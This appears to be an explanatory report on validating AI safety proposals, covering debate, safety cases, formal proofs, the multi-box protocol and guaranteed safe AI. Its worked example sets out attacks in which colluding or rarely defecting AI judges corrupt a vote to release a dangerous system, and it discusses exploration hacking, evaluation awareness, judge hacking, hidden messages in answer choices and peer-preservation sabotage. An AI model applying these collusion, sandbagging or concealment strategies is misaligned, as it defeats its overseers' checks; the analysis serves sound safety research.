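# Validating a safety proposal for superhuman AI: formal proof, adversarial simulation and red-team review

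## What there is to validate, and why superhuman ability makes it harder

A safety proposal for an AI system, also known as an alignment protocol, is a plan for training, overseeing or containing the system, together with the claim that the plan will keep the system safe. Many proposals are meant for superhuman systems, meaning systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Validating a proposal means finding out whether its claim is true. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs that the plan works under stated assumptions, experiments in which an adversary tries to defeat it, and critical reviews of the argument behind it.

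Debate is a convenient example of a safety proposal. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could never compare every destination in the world, but only has to settle that last point. The hope is that each debater learns to tell the truth because its opponent will expose a lie, so that a person can supervise systems that know far more than any person does.

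### The parts of a proposal

Someone who wants to know whether debate works has to check four things: the property claimed for it, the threat model, the assumptions, and whether the system built matches the system described. Any of these can be wrong even if the other three are right.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea in enough detail to show all four. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case's conclusion must be about the outcome, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a defining requirement, so a list of tests passed or standards followed is not enough.

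The property is what the system must do or must never do, and a specification is a precise statement of it. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the property is that the trained system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases. A system that meets this bound could still be dangerous if its few mistakes fell on questions where a mistake is ruinous. The sketch therefore includes a separate claim that errors at rate ε cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

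A threat model describes who or what may try to defeat the arrangement, and with what abilities and access. In the sketch, the threat is that an AI research agent inside an AI company sabotages the company's research, for instance by producing false results. One copy of the agent can only converse with staff, and another runs experiments in an offline datacentre that the developers reset after each task. The argument assumes that the agent is slightly but not extremely superhuman. The threat model does not cover a much stronger system or one with an internet connection.

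Assumptions are the statements about the system, the adversary or the world that the argument takes as given. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only observation can settle whether this holds in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues add that human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough, and that the debaters must not hold back in training, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a model might keep a strong counterargument from humans by never trying it, so that training never reinforces its use. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out, and they do not think anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument from their sketch.

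The last thing to validate is whether the formal model matches the real system. Irving and colleagues support debate with a theorem, but it assumes that the judge is an efficient algorithm and that play is optimal. The proposal uses a human judge, and real training may not produce optimal play. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) make the same point about ordinary programs in *BP*, a paper on what proofs about software mean. A proof applies to a formal model and does not establish that the deployed system behaves like that model. Their example is the row-hammer attack, which changes a cell of computer memory without writing to that cell. The usual models of memory assume this cannot happen, so an attack can compromise the machine even though the proof is still valid.

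### What a proof establishes

A formal proof is a derivation of a specification from assumptions in which a machine can check every step. The author writes the theorem and its derivation in a formal language, and a proof checker accepts the derivation only if each step follows by the rules of logic. The checker is a small program, such as the core of Lean or Rocq, two systems for writing formal mathematics. The validity of the derivation does not depend on who wrote it, which is a large part of the appeal when the author is an AI system that nobody fully trusts.

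Binary search, a short numerical program, illustrates the extent of the guarantee. It looks for a number in a sorted list by inspecting the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. If the remaining range runs from position *low* to position *high*, the middle position is (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down. For whole numbers, this midpoint always lies between *low* and *high*, so every step inspects a real entry and shrinks the range. The search must therefore end with the right answer for every sorted list.

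The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a proof of such a program in a well-known 1986 book and also tested the program. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program contains a bug. Bloch, a software engineer at Google, had written the same line into Java's standard library, where the bug went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The bug appears, for example, when the program searches a list of 1.5 billion entries for a number in the upper half. After one step, *low* is 750,000,000 and *high* is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, but a standard 32-bit integer can hold at most 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The sum wraps around to −2,044,967,297, half of that is still negative, and the program tries to read an entry at a position that does not exist.

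The argument is valid for whole numbers, which have no largest member, and a proof checker would have accepted it in that form. Dijkstra (1970) had already described the remedy in *Notes on Structured Programming*, which is to write down the properties of arithmetic that the proof assumes. For a small program that divides a number *a*, Dijkstra assumed exact arithmetic on integers from 0 to 2*a*. A similar assumption written next to binary search would have prompted readers to ask how long the list might get.

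The trusted base is everything a proof relies on without proving, including the specification. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, as the Lean manual explains, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Someone has to read the statement to check that, which is slow. Murray and van Oorschot relate that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, worked for about a week on the main theorem about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, before he understood it well enough to prepare two lectures. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people say which properties of which system they verified.

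The model of the machine or the world is in the trusted base too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other items, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the model predicts. The list is valuable because reviewers can concentrate on it instead of combing through the thousands of lines that the proof covers.

The proof checker also needs validating. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its core that let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted, and any theorem follows from "False". Even the strictest checking procedure in the Lean manual did not catch such a proof. An independently written checker did not have this bug but had another, and the person who discovered the Lean bug showed that one hostile proof could exploit both.

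### "For all", "there exists", and the search that finds nothing

A proof supports the claim that a property holds for all inputs. One failure is enough to refute that claim about the system that was running, because it shows an input for which the property does not hold. The failure is also easy to confirm, since anyone can run the same input again. For roughly this reason, Keles says they trust a bug report more readily than an announcement that somebody has verified a system.

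Testers usually report that they looked for a failure and did not find one. This shows only that the property held for the inputs they tried, which can be a very small fraction of the possible inputs. Dijkstra gave the example of a computer at the university in Eindhoven with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. He calculated that trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Similarly, a tester could run the faulty binary search on lists of every length up to a billion and never see the bug, because the sum cannot overflow until the list exceeds 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion. Bloch observes that lists of that size were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

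A search that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence than a proof, which covers untried cases within its model, and weaker than a found failure, which shows that the system can fail whatever happens in other cases. It does support a claim about failure rates if future inputs resemble past ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without incident, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that conclusion is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of covering a million without any. The inference also fails if conditions change, for instance if human drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, or if an adversary deliberately picks inputs that cause failures.

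### Running the system and attacking the argument

In an adversarial simulation, experimenters give an optimiser the goal of defeating the proposal and measure how often it succeeds. The optimiser may be a person, a search program or another AI model. To test debate, they could train one debater to win with false answers and count how often the judge accepts them.

A red-team review runs nothing. People or AI systems with instructions to find what is wrong read the proposal and the argument for it. Bentley's text describes the faulty line as one that "sets m to the average of l and u", and a hostile reader could have asked what happens when l + u is too large for the machine, without ever owning a computer with room for a billion entries. (AI companies commonly use "red-teaming" for attacks on a running model. That is adversarial simulation.)

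Adversarial simulation tests assumptions that nobody thought to write down, because the running system depends on them whether or not they appear in the argument. However, it reaches only the failures that its particular optimiser can find. Red-team review can cover systems that do not exist yet and situations too dangerous to stage, but it produces objections, which can be mistaken in a way that recorded failures cannot, so somebody still has to judge them.

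### When the system is more capable than its testers

Anyone can check whether binary search has worked by seeing whether the entry at the reported position is the right number. With a superhuman system, the testers may be unable to recognise a bad output. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. If it proposes a move, a weaker player cannot tell whether the move is good. The game can be played to the end, where even a novice can compare the scores, but a plan for a research project has no final score. The tasks in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would take a person 5 to 15 days each, and they warn that people may be unable to judge even the justification that a superhuman system gives for its answer. A system may also learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, a failure that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,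 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) discusses under the name "judge hacking". Such mistakes directly damage adversarial simulation, because the experiment records a success whenever the judge mistakes a failure for one.

The system may also find strategies that its testers did not think of. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a novice and a grandmaster. The novice can predict the result but not the moves, and a team of novices who found no way to beat a defence have learned little about what a grandmaster would do to it. Even human users find strategies that testing misses. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A "for all" proof has an advantage over testing because it covers strategies that nobody imagined, provided that the model can represent them. But a sufficiently capable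 system may look for what the model leaves out, or for bugs in the checker. The Lean manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for its strictest checks.

Unlike a multiplier, an AI system may behave differently under test if it can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Some current models have this ability and can change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Estimating a failure rate from a search that found no failures assumes that tested behaviour is a fair sample of later behaviour, which may not be true of such a system.

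Finally, the first serious failure may not be recoverable. Engineers have usually survived their mistakes and learned from them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The bug in binary search crashed a program and took one line to fix. But several prominent AI experts have argued that sufficiently advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity, which would leave no chance to fix the system and release a new version. There is disagreement about how likely AI systems are to develop goals that would lead to this outcome.

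Buhl and colleagues address the problem by restricting their claim to what they call low-stakes settings. Let ρ be the greatest harm any single decision can do, and *k* the delay before retraining can correct the system. The argument requires the product ρ*k* to be small compared with everything at stake. Faster retraining reduces *k*, which leaves some room for error. It does not help when a single decision could do irreversible damage, because ρ is already too large.

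## A worked example: one protocol examined by proof and by simulation

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) bases a safety proposal on the idea that other superhuman systems might be able to judge a superhuman system if people cannot, and supports it with a theorem. The theorem is short enough to check in full, and the protocol is simple enough to probe for weaknesses with arithmetic.

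### How the protocol works

Several superintelligent systems, built to be very different from each other, sit in isolated boxes. They cannot communicate with humans or directly with one another. Each may modify itself, if the others approve, until it is aligned with human values. It then submits a proof of its alignment, written in ordinary language. The other systems vote on requests for self-modification, on whether the proof is valid, and on reports that a system has hidden a message in a submission. Every system can read the submissions, but none can see how the others voted.

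The protocol needs a way to decide which votes were correct. Negozio rules out human judges because they are slow and the systems might fool them. The protocol instead looks for a "consistent group", the largest set of systems in which every pair agrees on at least a fraction τ of recent items. The majority vote within this group counts as correct. Systems gain reputation by voting with it and lose reputation by voting against it. A system may leave its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

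Negozio compares this to a professor questioning students who say a flat tire made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tire it was. Truthful students give the same answer, while liars have to guess. Similarly, isolated systems that judge correctly should agree, and isolated systems that lie should not be able to match their lies.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that every item has a correct verdict, either accept or reject. It also makes one assumption about honest systems and another about dishonest ones.

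- **Independent errors.** An honest system gives the correct verdict except with some fixed probability below one half. Its errors are independent from item to item and independent of other honest systems' errors.
- **Fair agreement.** If at least one system in a pair is dishonest, the two agree on any given item with probability exactly one half, independently from item to item.

So, given enough items and at least two honest systems, the consistent group almost certainly contains all the honest systems and no others.

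Negozio does not specify values for the protocol's parameters, so suppose there are ten systems and each honest one errs 10% of the time. Two honest systems agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. Any pair with a dishonest member agrees 50% of the time. A threshold between these two figures separates the honest pairs from the rest, unless, by chance, some pair's observed agreement rate is far from its expected value.

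Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often that can happen. For one pair judged on *m* items, the observed agreement is off by γ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2*m*γ²). Ten systems make 45 pairs, so with a tolerance of γ = 0.1, the probability that any pair is off by that much is at most 90e^(−0.02*m*). If no pair is off by that much, every honest pair agrees more than 72% of the time and every other pair less than 60%. With a threshold such as τ = 0.66, the honest systems then qualify as a group, and no group with a dishonest member does.

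The bound exceeds 1, and so is useless, until the systems have judged about 225 items. At 500 items it is 0.4%, and at 916 it drops below one in a million.

The proof is valid, but the theorem is suspiciously strong. Its bound needs only two honest systems and holds even if the other eight are dishonest. The fair-agreement assumption prevents the dishonest systems from agreeing with each other often enough to form a group that outnumbers the honest two.

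This assumption limits the theorem to dishonest systems that are no more accurate than a coin flip on any item. If a dishonest system gives the correct verdict on an item with probability *q*, and an honest system is right 90% of the time, the two agree with probability 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.8*q*. This equals one half only if *q* is one half.

Negozio justifies the assumption by pointing out that the systems are isolated and very different. But a dishonest system can vote more accurately than a coin flip without talking to the others. The protocol even encourages this, because Negozio assumes that all the systems want to be released, and release requires a good record of correct votes.

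### Two attacks on paper

The theorem describes each system by a few probabilities, so a person can run a small adversarial simulation by hand. The adversary decides how the dishonest systems vote, and the protocol's rules determine the result. The two attacks below and their arithmetic are this report's own, not Negozio's. They use the same ten systems, 10% error rate and threshold of 0.66, and assume that half the items deserve acceptance.

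Six dishonest systems accept every item. They agree with each other 100% of the time without exchanging a message, while the four honest systems agree with each other 82% of the time. An approver agrees with an honest system on 90% of the valid items and 10% of the invalid ones, or 50% overall. Two groups now pass the threshold, and Negozio's pseudocode picks the larger one, the six approvers.

From then on, every alignment proof counts as valid, so an honest system loses reputation whenever it rejects a bad one. The approvers also confirm every report of a hidden message, so a single false report gets an honest system terminated. In the pseudocode, the first system released faces no further check and then audits all later candidates, so the audits are worthless if that system is dishonest.

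A different mix of items would not help. If more than 70% of the items deserved acceptance, the approvers would agree with the honest systems often enough for all ten systems to form one group, and the approvers would still be the majority.

**Rare defection.** A dishonest system forms its judgements just as an honest one would, errors included, but reports the opposite on 1% of items. Its agreement with an honest system is 0.99 × 0.82 + 0.01 × 0.18, or about 81.4%. That is far above the threshold, so the system stays in the trusted group.

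Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. The defector's voting record looks like that of an honest system with an error rate of 10.8% instead of 10%, and the theorem allows honest systems to have different error rates. Over 1,000 items the defector lies only ten times, but it can save those lies for the alignment proofs of dangerous systems.

One defector has only one vote. But if six of the ten systems defect on the same invalid proof, and one of the six wrote it, then five defectors and four honest systems vote, because the author does not vote on its own proof. The defectors outvote the honest systems about 71% of the time, and would do so more often if they did not also make honest mistakes.

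Neither attack refutes the theorem, because both violate its fair-agreement assumption. The approvers agree with each other with probability 1, and the defector agrees with honest systems with probability 0.814. The proof is still useful to an attacker or a reviewer because it shows that bad luck is not a serious threat once there are enough items, and that coin-flipping liars are harmless in any number. Anyone looking for a way to corrupt the trusted group should therefore start with the assumptions. The arithmetic adds two simple behaviours that break one of them, and works out the consequences under reputation and release rules that the proof does not cover. Neither method can show whether real systems would vote this way, because a person chose the probabilities in both.

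### Changing how the protocol counts agreement

The approval attack is an old problem in peer prediction, the study of how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. These schemes usually pay each person according to how their report relates to other people's. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls it an "Achilles heel" of the field that participants can often earn more by all giving the same answer without looking at the question. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that, under fairly general conditions, people who are paid for simple agreement and adjust to what pays drift towards a consensus that carries no information.

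Dasgupta and Ghosh published a remedy in 2013, which Shnayder and colleagues extend. It rewards two participants for agreeing on the same task and subtracts a penalty if their answers to different tasks also agree. People who always give the same answer earn nothing, because they agree just as often on unrelated tasks. Applied to the ten systems above, the correction gives these results:

| Pair | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Difference |
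|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest systems | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| Two approvers | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| A rare defector and an honest system | 81.4% | 50% | 31.4 points |

Correcting for chance agreement removes the approvers from the trusted group but has little effect on the defector. The correction would be worth making anyway, because raw agreement overstates how well AI judges perform. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that, across 21 AI judges, raw agreement on one benchmark was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

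Another check has the same strength and weakness. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. This check would expose a system that approves everything, but not one that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are as consistent as the correct ones.

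*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. A small model predicts one participant's answer, first without and then with access to a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the improvement in the prediction. If everybody always gives the same answer, the prediction cannot improve and the reward is zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all participants share the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium (no participant gains by deviating alone) and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They also tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to deceive. Rewards computed with a model about sixty times smaller restored most of the deceptive model's lost truthfulness.

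These guarantees apply to participants who care only about their reward. Shnayder and colleagues mention someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business, a case that peer prediction doesn't cover. It doesn't cover the rare defector either, because the defector gives up a little reputation to get a dangerous system released.

### Would real systems vote this way?

Existing models can coordinate without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models games in which players succeed by choosing the same one of several equally good answers. The models often did as well as people or better. When told only to pick an answer, with no mention of other players, the models matched each other more often than people did. They did worse where the obvious choice depended on subtle cultural knowledge.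 When there are only two possible votes, isolated systems can also easily converge on "always accept" or "always reject", although Negozio expects the truth to be the only answer on which they can converge.

Isolated systems might also reach a bargain by predicting each other. *Multiple AIs in boxes evaluating each other's alignment*, a forum post, considers two boxed AIs that can read each other's source code. It tentatively concludes that two unaligned AIs would probably vouch for each other, because each could tell from the other's code that it would keep its side of a deal. Negozio tries to prevent this by giving the systems too little memory to simulate one another. However, every alignment proof comes with a description of its author's hardware and software, which the other systems can read.

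There is less evidence about rare defection. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes introduce errors on purpose to protect another model. A defector would tell this kind of lie, but the finding does not show that a model would lie only on the few votes that matter most.

Judges can also approve too much without any dishonesty. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check feedback on students' programs. The models typically accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Newer models may well do better. The result matters because the theorem assumes that an honest system is right more than half the time on every item. If nine independent judges each accepted 75% of invalid proofs, a majority vote would accept 95% of them, so voting would make the problem worse.

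The assumption that judges err independently is also doubtful. Nine honest judges with independent 10% error rates would accept only about one invalid proof in 1,100 by majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are, using nine models from seven developers and 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Some of these questions are ambiguous to people too, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

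Negozio relies on diversity to keep the systems' judgements independent, and on a conjecture that agents' opinions converge on the truth as they become more intelligent. The available evidence is discouraging on both counts. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but only reduced how often both models accepted the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. These models are all much weaker than the systems Negozio has in mind, so the pattern may not continue.

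Alignment proofs may also be harder to judge than any of these tasks, because they are written in ordinary language and no proof checker can verify them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts and 20 AI models grade mathematical proofs with planted errors. The experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, and none of the models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Those proofs had precise statements to prove, whereas Negozio does not formally define "aligned" and expects the systems to infer its meaning from how people use the word.

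Honest systems that share a mistake would still form the consistent group, and the protocol would record their mistake as the truth. Collecting more votes would not reveal it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone cannot identify an error that all the judges share. If every judge rates an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as those that accurate judges would give to an answer two points better. Telling these cases apart requires further assumptions or an outside measure of quality, such as a sample of items with known correct verdicts. Negozio's protocol has no such measure, because it keeps humans out of the process and uses the group's own verdicts as its standard of truth.

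## Proofs that an AI system meets a safety specification

Negozio's boxed systems write their proofs of alignment in ordinary language, and other AI systems vote on whether to accept them. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues named and defined in 2024, instead requires a formal proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. The proof must show that a system, or a single action, is unlikely to cause a specified kind of harm according to a mathematical model of the world, which is a more definite claim than "this system is aligned".

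### The three components and the gate

The architecture consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the possible outcomes of an action. The safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes whether the AI system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model predicts.

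The proof needs a world model because many safety properties concern the system's effects on the world. For example, a proof about a DNA synthesiser's software can show that the machine never makes a sequence on a given list. Proving that no other sequence it makes would cause illness also requires a mathematical model of human biology.

The AI system proposes each action to a gate, which lets the action through only if the verifier can certify it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body that built its Safeguarded AI programme around this idea, calls the gate a gatekeeper.

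In symbols, the world model *m* takes the current state *s* and an action *a*, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. The guarantee for the action is that

P(harm) ≤ ε for every distribution P in *m*(*s*, *a*),

where the specification defines "harm" and ε is the largest acceptable risk. The model returns a set because its authors may not know the odds. If they know that a valve sticks once in a thousand uses, one distribution is enough. If they know only that it sticks somewhere between once in a hundred and once in a million, the set contains all the possibilities and the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them. A guarantee can also cover a whole policy, meaning the rule by which a system chooses its actions, so that the gate need not examine each action separately.

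No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is safe. The gate can avoid this problem by rejecting any program submitted without a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table shows three points on each scale.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions left implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
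| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | A complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search that would eventually try every input | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The gate can accept proofs from an untrusted AI system, even a superhuman one, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare checking a proof to confirming that an object from a haystack is a needle.

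The gate also avoids an obstacle to proofs about neural networks themselves. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) notes that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A gate can check the network's outputs and ignore its parameters.

### One action, from proposal to approval

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system for a DNA sequence that codes for a useful enzyme. The laboratory will manufacture the sequence if the probability of harm is at most one in a million. DNA synthesis is one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, but the threshold here is only illustrative.

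The AI system designs a sequence and submits it with a proof that it meets this bound. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification defines harm, for example as usefulness for making a pathogen or a poison. If the world model gives a probability of harm between one in ten million and one in two million, the proof succeeds because even the higher figure is within the bound, and the synthesiser starts work.

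A second sequence resembles nothing biologists have studied, so the model can only place its probability of harm between one in ten million and one in a thousand. The sequence may well be harmless, but the gate blocks it because the model cannot exclude the worst case. If a model's ranges accurately reflect what is unknown, the gate will block a lot of useful work, so the people paying for that work have a reason to want narrower ranges.

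After a system is approved, a monitor can compare what happens with what the world model predicted, and switch to a simpler and more cautious backup if the two diverge. Stopping is a safe backup for a synthesiser, but not for a car on a motorway. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, describes a design for such cases. At each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still recover from the state the AI controller is about to put the system in. If two more steps would take the system outside the region where recovery is possible, the backup takes over. Engineers then have to prove that the backup can recover from anywhere in that region, but not that the AI controller is safe in general.

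A superhuman system might also hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all satisfy the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits of information to an accomplice (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The essay suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys one bit. Most practical problems have more than one good solution, and for these the essay suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry instead.

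All of this depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000. Raising the bound for 10,000 steps to 99% requires a δ of about one in a million, and the evidence for such a small δ has to come from observing the world.

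The formula also assumes that δ holds for the actions the AI system chooses, which is a strong assumption if the system is an adversary. A world model that wrongly clears one dangerous design in 10,000 would stop nearly all accidents, but a system that submitted a million dangerous designs would get about a hundred through. Even a system without bad intentions will tend to learn which designs the model rates as safer than they are if its training rewards approval.

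### The claim that only proof will do

In 2023, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, made the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to be confident of safety against a powerful adversary. They subtitled their paper "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Testers can always miss a flaw that a more capable attacker would find, whereas a proof covers every attack in a defined class.

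Dalrymple and colleagues extend their plan to hardware, to prevent physical attacks like row-hammer. Each sensor, memory device and processor would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. Engineers would then build larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of their parts.

If testing is inadequate, proof may be too, because the adversary can still exploit whatever the formal model leaves out. Someone could accept everything Tegmark and Omohundro say about testing and still conclude that nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

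The other advocates claim less. Dalrymple and colleagues say there may be other routes to strong guarantees, such as extracting a readable policy from a neural network and proving properties of that policy. They want guaranteed safe AI to be one part of a portfolio. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers only systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly, because they could manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do this might act in ways that no existing world model describes.

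### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson wrote a detailed critique of the approach, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers point by point. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson expects that any guarantees about AI will also apply to simplified models and not to the world.

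Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects that the architecture only shifts the problem from persuading doubters that an AI system is safe to persuading them that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing what might go wrong and asking why each possibility would or would not be a problem.

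The essay answers both by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model. This is an advantage, as the bug in binary search illustrates. But a written assumption can still be false, and a model that predicts disease would contain an enormous number of assumptions, many about things biologists have not yet worked out.

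The dispute is sharpest over DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring synthesisers to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and estimates that scientists do not know what around 40% of the RNA in humans is. The calculations would also involve quantum chemistry.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, "below 50 degrees" is a true description of a room at 21 degrees. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for much that cannot. The essay argues that checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and establishing that no pair lets the virus in, would be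 enough to show that the virus cannot infect people, without simulating a human body. This check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

The check is far easier than simulating a body, but it would still need a reliable model of how proteins interact, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to it on a smaller scale. It also answers a narrower question than the original, because a poison can harm people without any virus entering a cell. The essay concedes that its wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities.

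A still narrower property, which Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easier early goals, is that a synthesiser cannot make certain named pathogens. Writing the list of pathogens would require a great deal of biological knowledge, but the proof would require very little.

**Starting conditions.** Dickson also points out that a model of physics cannot predict anything without a starting state, and that nobody can measure the relevant parts of the world in enough detail to provide one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone.

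According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a model can start from ranges instead of exact data unless it has to predict exact values. The essay mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hardest to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

The robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, but its model had no certified error bound, so it doesn't show that anyone can prove how rough a model is. Predicted ranges also tend to grow. If a system doubles every error at each step, an uncertainty of 0.1 degrees becomes more than 100 degrees after ten steps, and the prediction is still true but too wide to be useful. The essay accepts this limit and recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that are not dominated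 by chaos, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. They suggest leaving human behaviour unspecified and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe whatever the people in the model do. This could work for a car, which can keep enough distance to stop whichever way a pedestrian steps, but it would not work for a conversation, because almost any useful sentence could cause harm if the listener might respond in any way.

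The critics and defenders largely agree on this point. The defenders do not consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). That excludes some of the systems people worry about most. For example, the AI research agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case converses with the staff it might try to deceive.

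Engineers can avoid needing a world model by proving a narrower claim. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a verified layer between an AI system and everything outside it. The system's outputs must be actions that the layer recognises, and the proof shows that no sequence of these actions gets a forbidden one through. The proof does not cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, or the consequences of permitted actions. For example, such a layer could guarantee that an AI system sends e-mail only to approved addresses, but not that the e-mails are true.

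### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would only predict outcomes, so somebody would still have to specify which ones are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm based on cause and effect, which they describe as just a starting point. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

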